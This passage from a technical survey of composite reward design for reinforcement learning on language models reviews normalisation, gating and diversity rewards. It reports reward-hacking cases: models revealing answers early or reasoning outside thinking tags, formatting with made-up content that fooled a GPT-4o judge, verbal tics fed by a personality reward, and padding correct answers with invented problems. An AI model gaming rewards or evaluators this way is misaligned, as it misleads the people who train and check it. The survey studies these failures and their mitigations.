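Dividing by the spread also amplifies random error in the scores. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies models that act over several steps, shows that this division puts a lower bound on the squared error of the update, and that the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. If a judge gives eight essays almost the same score, the division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences between the scores into full-size advantages.

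One response is to leave out the division, as Chen and colleagues do. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) recommends this for agents in simulated households and shops when an extra reward varies more than the task reward, and reports that separate normalisation did worse. But when Liu and colleagues left out the division in their tool-call test, none of the model's outputs had the correct format. Their correctness score ran from −3 to 3 and their format score from 0 to 1. In groups where correctness was tied, division would have magnified the format differences, which is probably how the model trained with ordinary GRPO learned the format. So magnification can be useful when the minor term rewards something the model has to learn.

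Ranks offer a less extreme solution. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, replace each score with its position in the group of $N$ answers, scaled to run from −1 to 1:

$$\text{CRank} = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1} - 1$$

Tied answers share the middle rank of their tie, so in the format example the failing essay gets −1 and each passing essay gets about +0.07. No term can contribute more than 1 in either direction. However, ranks discard the size of a difference, so an essay that is barely worse than the rest gets the same −1 as a terrible one.

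### Results on open-ended text

Several groups have since compared separate normalisation with GRPO on tasks that have no answer key.

*RankBuffer* trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on general chat prompts, each with three to five criteria. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search the web and write research reports. Song and colleagues trained a model to talk with a simulated dementia patient, using a reward that covered the care task, the manner of the conversation and the patient's state. Ye and colleagues rewarded image captions for the share of correct and useful statements, coverage of a reference caption, and clear language.

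| Task and measure | GRPO | Separate normalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 72.7 | 64.4 | *RankBuffer* |
| General chat, Arena-Hard v2 | 27.5 | 20.1 | *RankBuffer* |
| General chat, WildBench v2 | 46.6 | 45.1 | *RankBuffer* |
| Writing, WritingBench | 65.4 | 64.9 | *RankBuffer* |
| Research reports, after one pass through the data | 42.8 | 40.6 | Yang and colleagues |
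| Research reports, after two passes | 41.2 | 50.7 | Yang and colleagues |
| Caregiver dialogue, quality (0–1) | 0.67 | 0.74 | Song and colleagues |
| Image captions, accuracy and coverage | 38.0 | 52.0 | Ye and colleagues |

The results conflict. *RankBuffer* and Yang and colleagues each used one judge for both training and evaluation, so their results may partly reflect how well each model learned to score highly with that judge. Song and colleagues' result is more convincing because they evaluated with Claude Opus 4.7, which belongs to a different family from both their policy and their training judge. The research reports show that short experiments can mislead, since GRPO was ahead after one pass but later fell behind.

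The gap is largest for captions. The model scored 43.3 before training, so GRPO on the summed reward made it worse. Its captions also shrank from an average of 131 words to 96, while those from the model trained with separate normalisation grew to 203. A short caption contains fewer statements that could be wrong, so high precision may have made up for poor coverage in the summed reward.

The result may depend on what the terms measure. Correctness, coverage and language are quite different aspects of a caption, while several criteria graded by one judge can overlap. If the scores for those criteria barely vary, normalising each one separately magnifies the noise several times over. None of these experiments tests that explanation directly.

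GDPO's advantage over GRPO is also less consistent outside open-ended text than Liu and colleagues found. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on programming with a reward of seven terms. Averaged over four benchmarks, the methods were within 0.2 points of each other at three smaller model sizes, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead at the largest (7 billion parameters). Their own method keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor, basing it on the correlations between terms instead of how much the terms vary, so a small difference in a minor term stays small. It beat both methods on average at every size, by 2.6 points over GDPO at the largest, but they did not test it on essays.

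*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, lists four failed variants of GDPO on a task with a correctness score. None beat a baseline that counted the secondary terms only when the answer was correct. According to the logs, the other terms diluted the correctness signal. One of the four runs ended because it ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against the method in general.

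Another approach sets the weights from a larger sample. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes SAW, which reweights each term according to how much it varies, relative to its average, over a whole batch. One odd essay in a group of 16 should then have less effect.

### Weights and gates

The obvious way to protect a hard objective is to give it a larger weight. Liu and colleagues tested this in the mathematics experiment, where keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. When the two rewards were simply added, a short wrong answer scored 1, the same as a long correct one. With the smallest model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

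They then kept the weight of correctness at 1 for a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the weight of length. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME answers over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. Part of the reason is probably that the weight can cancel out under GRPO. On a hard question, all 16 answers may be wrong, so only length varies and its weight makes no difference.

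The remedy they recommend is gating, which pays the easy reward $r_k$ only if the hard reward $r_l$ has reached a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_k = r_k \cdot \mathbf{1}[r_l \ge t]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. With this rule, a wrong answer scores 0 at any length, so brevity can no longer make up for a mistake. A long correct answer scores 1 and a short correct answer scores 2.

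| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gating raised accuracy and let more answers run long, as intended. On the other four mathematics tests, accuracy rose or fell by less than two points, so the benefit is clear only on the hardest questions. The weights also became more useful after gating, since lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers.

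An essay has no answer key to serve as a gate, so designers need a threshold on something they can measure. Ye and colleagues use length, adding the language term to the reward only if a caption is between half and twice as long as the reference caption. Captions averaged 203 words with this gate and 90 with the ordinary alternative, a penalty that grows with the distance from an acceptable length. Scores for accuracy and coverage were about equal, but the gated model did better when judges compared whole captions and when another model answered questions from them. The lower limit was necessary, because with only an upper limit, captions shrank to 80 words and accuracy and coverage fell from 52.0 to 39.4.

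The penalty in Tencent's RLMR serves a similar purpose by pushing every rule-breaking answer below the group's average. Song and colleagues go further in their caregiver dialogues. If a safety judge finds a serious violation, such as coercing the patient, they discard the dialogue's other scores and assign a fixed negative advantage, $-\lambda$. Adding this veto to GDPO reduced violations from 7.6 to 2.8 percent of dialogues and lowered the quality score slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. In the full method, $\lambda$ must exceed 5 to guarantee that every unsafe dialogue ranks below every safe one, because a safe dialogue can score as low as −5 on its five ranked terms.

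A gate is only as reliable as the scorer it depends on. If a policy learns to fool a quality judge, it receives the quality reward and every other reward gated on the judge's score. If the threshold is so high that almost no answer reaches it, the gated term gives the model almost no training signal.

### Compressing each score before adding

A gate has a sharp edge, and an essay just below the threshold loses the whole payment. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, limit compensation more gradually. They start from reward models trained on pairs of answers. They choose a reference score $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ for each property and prompt, which stands for a good enough answer, and replace the plain sum with

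$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

$\sigma$ turns each difference into the probability that the answer beats the reference on that property. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements are independent for a given answer, that product is the probability that the answer beats the reference on every property, so the sum behaves like a logical AND.

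In their example, a balanced answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, while a lopsided answer has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. A chance of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of about 2.2, so the balanced answer totals 4.4. The lopsided answer's raw scores are about −0.2 and 4.6, which also total 4.4, so training on the plain sum favours neither. Multiplying each answer's two chances gives 0.81 for the balanced answer and about 0.45 for the lopsided one. Training on the transformed reward with a KL penalty coefficient of 1 therefore favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8.

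The compression also reduces the incentive to keep raising a score that is already high. Under the same penalty, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies its relative probability by 10 with the raw reward but by only 1.01 with the transformed one. A reward model probably can't distinguish such answers reliably, so the raw reward would mostly reinforce the reward model's errors.

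They tested the method on dialogues that should be both helpful and harmless, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and an older training algorithm, PPO. A larger reward model, not used in training, judged the answers. An answer succeeded only if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, and the gap was largest when the policy had moved far from the starting model. When they trained for one property at a time, the transformation also reduced two known shortcuts: formatting answers as lists to seem helpful, and telling users to consult a professional to seem harmless.

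Compressing the scores without a reference for each prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. If the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the answers are good. If it is too high, the curve is almost straight in the range where the answers fall, and the method is nearly the same as a plain sum. In the combined training, Wang and colleagues set the helpfulness reference at the score that a quarter of the starting model's answers exceeded.

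The formula suits some terms of a composite essay reward better than others. A reward model's score can be interpreted as a preference, as the formula requires, but a word count or a format check can't, so a designer would first have to convert it into a probability. The AND also makes a faulty term more harmful. The penalty keeps growing as a score falls far below the reference, so an essay that one faulty term rates very badly can't make up for it with excellent scores on all the others.

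## How do models exploit rewards for format and style?

A reward can depend on the form of an answer in three ways. A rule can check required structure, such as whether the reasoning and final answer are in the right tags. A judge or reward model can give higher scores to answers with headings, bullet points and bold text, even though nobody designed it to. A model can also score tone or personality, such as playfulness.

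Policies have exploited all three, but most of the detailed evidence comes from tasks with short answers, namely maths problems, multiple-choice medical questions, and factual questions answerable with a name or date. OpenAI's account of a personality reward concerns ordinary chat. The only case from long writing is LongWriter-Zero, which tended to open with stock phrases. Wu and colleagues traced this to their writing reward model.

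### Why policies learn required structure first

Under GRPO, a pass-or-fail check teaches the policy something only if some answers in a group pass and others fail. If each answer passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ answers is mixed in this way is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

Suppose an untrained model already puts its answer in the right tags 44 percent of the time. With eight answers per prompt, 99 percent of groups contain both correctly and incorrectly tagged answers, so almost every prompt helps it learn the tags. If the same model solves a hard problem only 2 percent of the time, 15 percent of groups contain both right and wrong solutions, and the rest don't help it learn to solve the problem.

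*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves more generally that if a reward varies little across the starting policy's answers, both the training reward and the true reward rise slowly. A pass-or-fail check with pass rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which in this example is more than twelve times larger for the tags than for the hard problem.

The required structure is also the same for every prompt, so a model that has learned to close its tags can do so in every response. Knowing why leaves change colour, by contrast, doesn't help it explain the causes of the French Revolution.

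In the mathematics runs of *GHPO* (2025), the format reward was near its maximum early in training under both algorithms tested, while their accuracy differed. This is harmless in itself, since a policy should learn to use the required tags. It becomes a problem when correct answers are so rare that the policy can earn reward only for the tags. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which the format reward climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near 0, so the total reward rises even though the model isn't learning to answer correctly.

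### Structure as the only reward

A small open testbed shows how much damage a format reward can do by itself. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, trained on 100 grade-school maths problems. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in tags. Each of the three 100-step GRPO runs used a different reward. Accuracy here is the share of answers whose last number is correct.

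| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 accuracy + 0.3 format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

In the format-only run, most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps, when it fell to 0.060 while format compliance reached 0.967. The format reward did not depend on whether the number in the tags was correct, so it did not penalize wrong arithmetic. In the accuracy-only run, the model almost stopped using the tags. The weighted sum of the two rewards improved both measures, which suggests that even a format term that is easy to satisfy can be safe if another term rewards correct content. Each reward had only one run, with 50 test problems, so the small gains in accuracy may be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the format-only run's fall to 0.025.

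A larger set of maths experiments had the opposite result. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for writing its solution in a valid mathematical format. Its average score on three benchmarks rose from 36.6 to 51.6, close to the 53.0 it reached when they rewarded correct answers. About 85 percent of the improvement came in the first 15 steps, and the score barely rose after that. A Llama model that started at 18.7 reached 30.4 with the format reward and 38.7 with the correctness reward.

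The likely explanation is that these models could already do much more mathematics than their scores showed. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model averaged 0.3 before training and 13.2 after format-only training, and it probably didn't learn that much mathematics from a format check. A format reward can help when poor presentation is hiding the model's ability. Once the presentation is fixed, the reward can't bring further improvement, and in the small testbed the policy then lost abilities it already had.

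Two papers on mathematics give different advice on how to include the format term. *What Broke & Why* recommends gating it on correctness. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that adding a format reward often works best and that complicated conditional rules can reduce accuracy. Its example is a rule that allows fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer. The rule was meant to stop the model from trailing off into gibberish, but it could make training collapse early. This example is a warning against restricting what the model may write more than against gating.

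### The right tags with the wrong contents

Gating cannot stop a policy from passing the format check while defeating its purpose. In *Med-RLVR*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The model had to reason in a thinking block and then give the letter of its answer in separate tags. An invalid format scored −1, a wrong answer in a valid format scored 0 and a right one scored 1, so format earned no positive reward without a correct answer.

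The model first ignored the tags, then used them but reasoned wordily, and then reasoned concisely. It then began opening the thinking block with a sentence like "The correct answer is C" and drastically shortened its reasoning. Later it wrote its step-by-step reasoning before the thinking block and left only the conclusion inside. By the end, most of the reasoning was back in the block, but some answers still used these shortcuts.

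Zhang and colleagues suspect that multiple choice encourages this, because the possible answers are already in the prompt and an early guess is often right. When they penalised early answers, the model gave the answer away in other wordings. They saw similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model. On a different set of health questions, the trained model was still about 8 percentage points more accurate than a conventionally fine-tuned one. This reward was incomplete in the sense used earlier, because the rule checked the tags correctly but no term covered the reasoning inside them.

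Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, added a penalty for each of the two exploits:

$$R_{\text{total}} = w_b R_{\text{binary}} - w_a P_{\text{answer}} - w_s P_{\text{structural}}$$

The weights are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.3. $R_{\text{binary}}$ is +1 for a correct answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The definition does not cover a correct answer in the wrong format.

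$P_{\text{answer}}$ targets answers that the model reveals early. A small language model converts the thinking block and a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is" into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. $S$ is the highest cosine similarity between the block and any phrase on the list, and the penalty is

$$P_{\text{answer}} = \begin{cases} S & \text{if } S > \tau_{\text{answer}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

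$P_{\text{structural}}$ targets reasoning outside the thinking block. It is a fixed amount $\lambda_s$ if more than $\tau_{\text{preamble}}$ words come before the block, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the thinking block contains only "The correct answer is ketotifen eye drops", its similarity to the list is 0.8, and the answer is right. The total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. This is less than the exploit received before, but a lucky guess still scores higher than careful reasoning with a wrong conclusion, which gets 0. Also, because the whole block is compared with short phrases, a block that reveals the answer and then justifies it at length may fall below the threshold and avoid the penalty.

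Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 medical questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two sets. The second set covers topics outside the training data. The hacking rate is the share of responses that show either exploit.

| Model and test set | Accuracy, without → with penalties | Hacking rate, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same kind of questions | 0.34 → 0.40 | 0.23 → 0.05 |
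| Qwen, other health questions | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.45 → 0.20 |
| Llama, same kind of questions | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.11 → 0.06 |
| Llama, other health questions | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.32 → 0.36 |

The penalties clearly worked for Qwen. Llama's hacking rate on the first set was only 0.03 before fine-tuning, so the penalties partly reversed a problem that fine-tuning had introduced. On the second set, both measures got worse for Llama.

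The same detectors also set the penalties and measure the hacking rate, so any wording that escapes the penalty goes uncounted. In a separate comparison, the penalties reduced the overall violation rate from 13 to 2 percent, but nearly all the violations were text before the thinking block. Early answers made up at most 1 percent of responses even without the penalties, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the more elaborate of the two penalties works. Fifteen people preferred the trained Llama model's responses to the original model's, but this does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the other fine-tuning.

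### Headings, bullets and bold text

Designers who add a format rule know that they are rewarding format, but they may not notice when a score meant to measure quality or correctness also favors headings or bold text.

Reward hacking through format probably begins with people's slight preference for formatted answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French arena in which people choose between two models' answers. After adjusting for the model and for other formatting, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19 percent higher odds of winning. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, that would raise the chance from 50 to about 54 percent. For lists, the odds were 6.6 percent higher. These are correlations, and answers with more bold text may also differ in other ways.

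Models trained on human choices show a much stronger preference for structured answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature. For example, one version might name three benefits of exercise in a sentence, and the other might list them as numbered points. Models favored the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5 percent of the pairs where only one answer had structure.

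The reward models' preference for lists partly matches that of human readers, at least for short chat questions. The models disagreed with the majority of readers on only about 15 percent of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features tested. For vague answers and for unnecessary jargon, they disagreed on over 50 percent. In essays, the risk is that the policy will use lists where an argument needs connected prose.

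A small amount of biased data is enough to make a reward model prefer certain formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting to a clean dataset and falsely labelled the formatted answer as better. Pairs with bold text made up 0.7 percent of the training data, and pairs with lists 1.4 percent. The resulting reward model preferred bold text 89.0 percent of the time and lists 92.5 percent.

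LLM judges have similar preferences, though these vary widely between judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with markdown formatting and one in plain prose. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Formatting bias |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
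| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

On a subset of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53 percent of the time, and the other four judges between 73 and 97 percent. Newer models have replaced all these judges, so the ranking matters less than the size of the differences.

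A reward model can also miss formatting that matters. In *RLAR* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained against any of three reward models scored 0 on GSM8K, a grade-school maths benchmark. The instructions required four hash marks before the answer, but the policy put its answers in a box, the format for another benchmark. Its arithmetic may have been correct. The reward models had not penalised it for ignoring the instruction.

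### A judge that headings could fool

*When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a policy that exploited a judge's preference for certain formatting. Jinyan Su found the problem by accident while comparing reward mixtures for another project. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer, and its judgment was the only reward. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, accuracy as judged by GPT-4o rose from about 30 to 95 percent on HotpotQA and from about 5 to 95 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the model had never trained on.

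The model had started to write longer responses with headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", some of them with made-up content, but it had not learned the answers. Su checked 150 SimpleQA answers from the end of training. GPT-4o marked 31.3 percent as correct, but only 6.7 percent of all the answers contained the reference answer, and about 85 percent of those marked correct did not. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7 percent as a share of the answers marked correct, but the results table shows that it is a share of all answers.) The post does not explain why the 31.3 percent is so much lower than the 95 percent on the training curve. The judge's grading was consistent, with a SimpleQA total between 32 and 34 percent over five repeated gradings.

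Su then asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to various models' answers without changing the content, and had GPT-4o grade them again. Answers from models that had not learned the exploit gained 7 to 13 percentage points, or 12 to 17 when a newer OpenAI model did the reformatting. The exploiting model's answers mostly gained nothing or lost a few points, presumably because their formatting already suited the judge. However, its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o did the reformatting.

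The models in this test may have corrected some wrong answers while reformatting them. If the stronger model did so more often, that would also explain its larger gains. Su does not report how many of the reformatted answers contained the reference. This uncertainty matters because GPT-4o was the least biased judge in Soumik's test. Both findings can be right, since Soumik's judges chose between two answers with the same content, while Su's judge decided whether a single answer matched a reference. A judge that shows little bias in one kind of grading may show more in another.

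The exploit appeared in only one of the 16 runs. The same reward did not produce it in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3.5-9B-Base, or in Qwen3-4B when training used only maths or mixed HotpotQA with maths and questions the model should decline to answer. Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, which contained many examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt that asks whether two answers mean the same thing. The exploit has not recurred in many further runs. The shorter prompt may be the reason, but the new judge also runs at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its verdicts. An exploit this rare could also easily have failed to recur by chance.

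### A reward for personality

Tone is harder to check than tags or headings. The best-documented case of models exploiting a reward for tone comes from a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175 percent and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Usage rose again with GPT-5.4.

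At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, so goblins were mentioned nearly 80 times as often in a Nerdy answer as in any other. The company compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets the company examined.

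The scorer may not have misjudged any single answer, because a goblin metaphor may well be playful. The habit became a fault through repetition across thousands of conversations, which a reward that scores each answer separately cannot measure. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression with only a weak connection to what the context needs, and notes that frequency alone is not enough to identify one. For example, when OpenAI looked for other creature words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

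The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but creature mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can make such a spread worse. The reward favours a playful style, and some rewarded answers mention creatures, so the model mentions them more often. Some of its outputs then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, and the habit grows stronger. OpenAI found many answers with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

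OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered those words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and its creature mentions rose again even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, which suppresses the habit without removing it from the model.

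Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested when such a habit spreads. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that always mentioned goblins, each time under one of 15 system prompts, and did the same with three other behaviours. The farther a prompt's internal representation was from that of the model's default persona, the more the behaviour stayed confined to that prompt (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). Models trained to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned them almost everywhere. The models learned by imitating examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the experiment corresponds more closely to the fine-tuning part of OpenAI's loop than to the reward.

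They also propose a KL penalty that keeps a reference persona close to its original behaviour while the model trains under another prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced reward hacking from 42–55 percent to at most 0.2 percent under every prompt tested, and the model kept its accuracy gains. They have not shown that the penalty works for a reward that scores tone.

Training a model to have a certain personality can also make its answers less accurate. Wu, Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and they agreed with false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall, so a designer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

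## How do models exploit rewards for diversity?

A reward that scores each answer separately, as OpenAI's personality reward did, can't penalise a model for giving everyone much the same answer. If one kind of answer reliably scores highest, reinforcement learning makes it more and more likely, and equally good alternatives disappear.

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO on 10,000 chat prompts, using a reward model that scored quality. On a benchmark that samples several answers to each prompt, the average number of meaningfully different answers fell from 5.28 to 2.08. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a GRPO-trained model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. It recommended Tokyo 97 times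 and New York three times.

This matters to a writer who wants ten different ideas for a story, but not to a user who asks once. Sampling with more randomness helps only a little. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) raised the sampling temperature of an ordinary Llama model from 1.0 to 1.2, and the average distance between its stories rose from 0.125 to 0.138. A model they trained for diversity reached 0.215 at a temperature of only 0.8.

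Designers also use diversity rewards to prevent other exploits. *RebuttalAgent* (2026) describes a model that drafts replies to academic reviewers. Without a diversity term, the model wrote repetitive templates that had the right structure and still scored well. The added term rewards replies that differ in meaning from a fixed set of generic ones.

"Diversity" can mean variety of wording within one text, which LongWriter-Zero's repetition check was meant to protect, or difference among several answers to the same prompt. A story can have varied wording but the same plot as nine others written for the same prompt. In Li and colleagues' GRPO run, a measure of distinct four-word sequences fell only from 93.9 to 92.8 percent, while the number of different answers fell by more than half.

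### Measuring difference

Suppose a model writes three openings for a story:

- A: The keeper lit the lamp at dusk.
- B: As night fell, an old man kindled his lantern.
- C: The keeper stole the boat at dusk.

A and B describe much the same event, and C begins a different story.

The simplest measure, distinct-n, is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. These openings contain 20 pairs of neighbouring words. "The keeper" and "at dusk" each occur twice, so there are 18 different pairs and distinct-2 is 0.90. But A and B share no pairs, while A and C share two, so A and B count as more different even though they describe the same event. Self-BLEU, which measures how much each answer's word sequences overlap with those of the others, has the same weakness.

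An embedding model compares meanings instead, as in Tarek and Beheshti's penalty for early answers. If $e_i$ is the vector for text $i$, a common distance is

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)}{2}$$

If the cosine similarity is 0.9 for A and B and 0.4 for each of the other pairs, the distances are 0.05, 0.30 and 0.30, and their average is 0.22.

A set of texts can have a high average distance and still contain near-duplicates. When Chen and colleagues rewarded average distance in the city test, New Orleans and Asheville made up 85 of the 100 recommendations, because two clusters that are far apart are enough to produce a high average. They therefore score the whole set by the determinant of its similarity matrix, which equals the squared volume that the vectors span and drops to zero if two of them are identical. The three openings score 0.16, while three equally spaced openings with the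 same average distance would score 0.40. With the determinant as the reward, the model recommended 11 different cities, although Budapest still made up 45 of the 100 answers.

The Vendi score, another set-level measure, estimates the effective number of different answers. It divides the similarity table by the number of answers and uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

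The three openings score 2.0, which matches a reader's impression that they tell two stories. With real texts, the score depends on whether the embedding model's similarities agree with a reader's judgment.

### Correct answers with random text attached

Both of the clearest exploits come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen maths model on GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark. Their method, DQO, samples $k$ answers and maximises

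$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x, y_i) + \alpha \log \det L(y_1, \dots, y_k)$$

minus a KL penalty. Here $r$ is the quality reward, $L$ is the similarity table and $\alpha$ is the weight of diversity. In practice they add 1 to each diagonal entry of the table, because the logarithm of a determinant near zero is a huge negative number.

When $r$ checked only the final answer, the model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. On a problem about how many coins Gretchen had, the model correctly answered 110, then wrote a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five and began to solve it. The extra text didn't affect the answer check, but it moved the response's embedding away from those of the other responses.

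Chen and colleagues then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between prompt and response to reduce the reward for off-topic padding. The model adapted by padding its responses with related material. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks added up to five hours, it made up and solved a new problem about how long Bobby had to walk his dog.

They saw no such padding when a reward model scored the whole response, and they used one in their main experiments, including those on maths. They give examples of the exploits but don't report how often these occurred.

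A reward model that scores the whole response does not protect quality if diversity has too much weight. In a test on general instructions, Chen and colleagues reduced the number added to the diagonal from 1 to 0.1, which penalizes near-duplicates much more heavily. The share of distinct words rose from 0.28 to 0.57, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

At the normal setting, people compared DQO's answers with those of a model trained on quality alone. They rated DQO's more diverse on 17 of 18 prompts and equally diverse on the other. The paper calls these ratings highly correlated with GPT-4o-mini's, but the correlation across the 18 prompts is only about 0.4.

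### Longer and longer solutions

The second exploit appeared in DIVER, a method for competition mathematics that Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, tested mainly on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wanted the model to try different routes to a solution. One of their measures is the average of 1 minus the BLEU overlap with each other answer in the group. The other is the share of an answer's formulas that no other answer contains:

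$$\text{ED}(o_i) = \frac{|F(o_i) \setminus F_{-i}|}{|F(o_i)|}$$

$F(o_i)$ is the set of formulas in answer $o_i$, and $F_{-i}$ contains all the formulas in the other answers.

When they paid this bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the answers became extremely long and test accuracy dropped badly. A length penalty stopped the growth but did not restore accuracy. Wrong answers may be an easy way to earn the bonus, since there are few correct ways to write a step and endless incorrect ones. Paying the bonus only to correct answers worked:

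$$r_i' = r_i + \lambda\, r_i^{\text{div}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer } i \text{ is correct}]$$

With this gate, the model averaged 42.3 to 43.1 on six maths benchmarks, depending on the measure, compared with 40.7 for a GRPO variant without the diversity reward.

Hu and colleagues also present a proof that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. But their formula makes an answer's total bonus proportional to its final diversity score, so two equally correct answers can receive different rewards. The experiments are better evidence of what the bonus does than the proof is.

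A correctness gate would not have stopped Chen and colleagues' model from padding its answers, because those answers were already correct. DIVER also caps the bonus and lowers its weight during training, which limits the reward for padding and may be part of the reason its gate was enough. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), whose model rewrites training examples, uses a similar gate but measures distances only among rewrites that pass the task check. It rewards each of these rewrites for how much it adds to the set's diversity, so failed rewrites don't affect the others' diversity scores.

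### Multiplying diversity by quality

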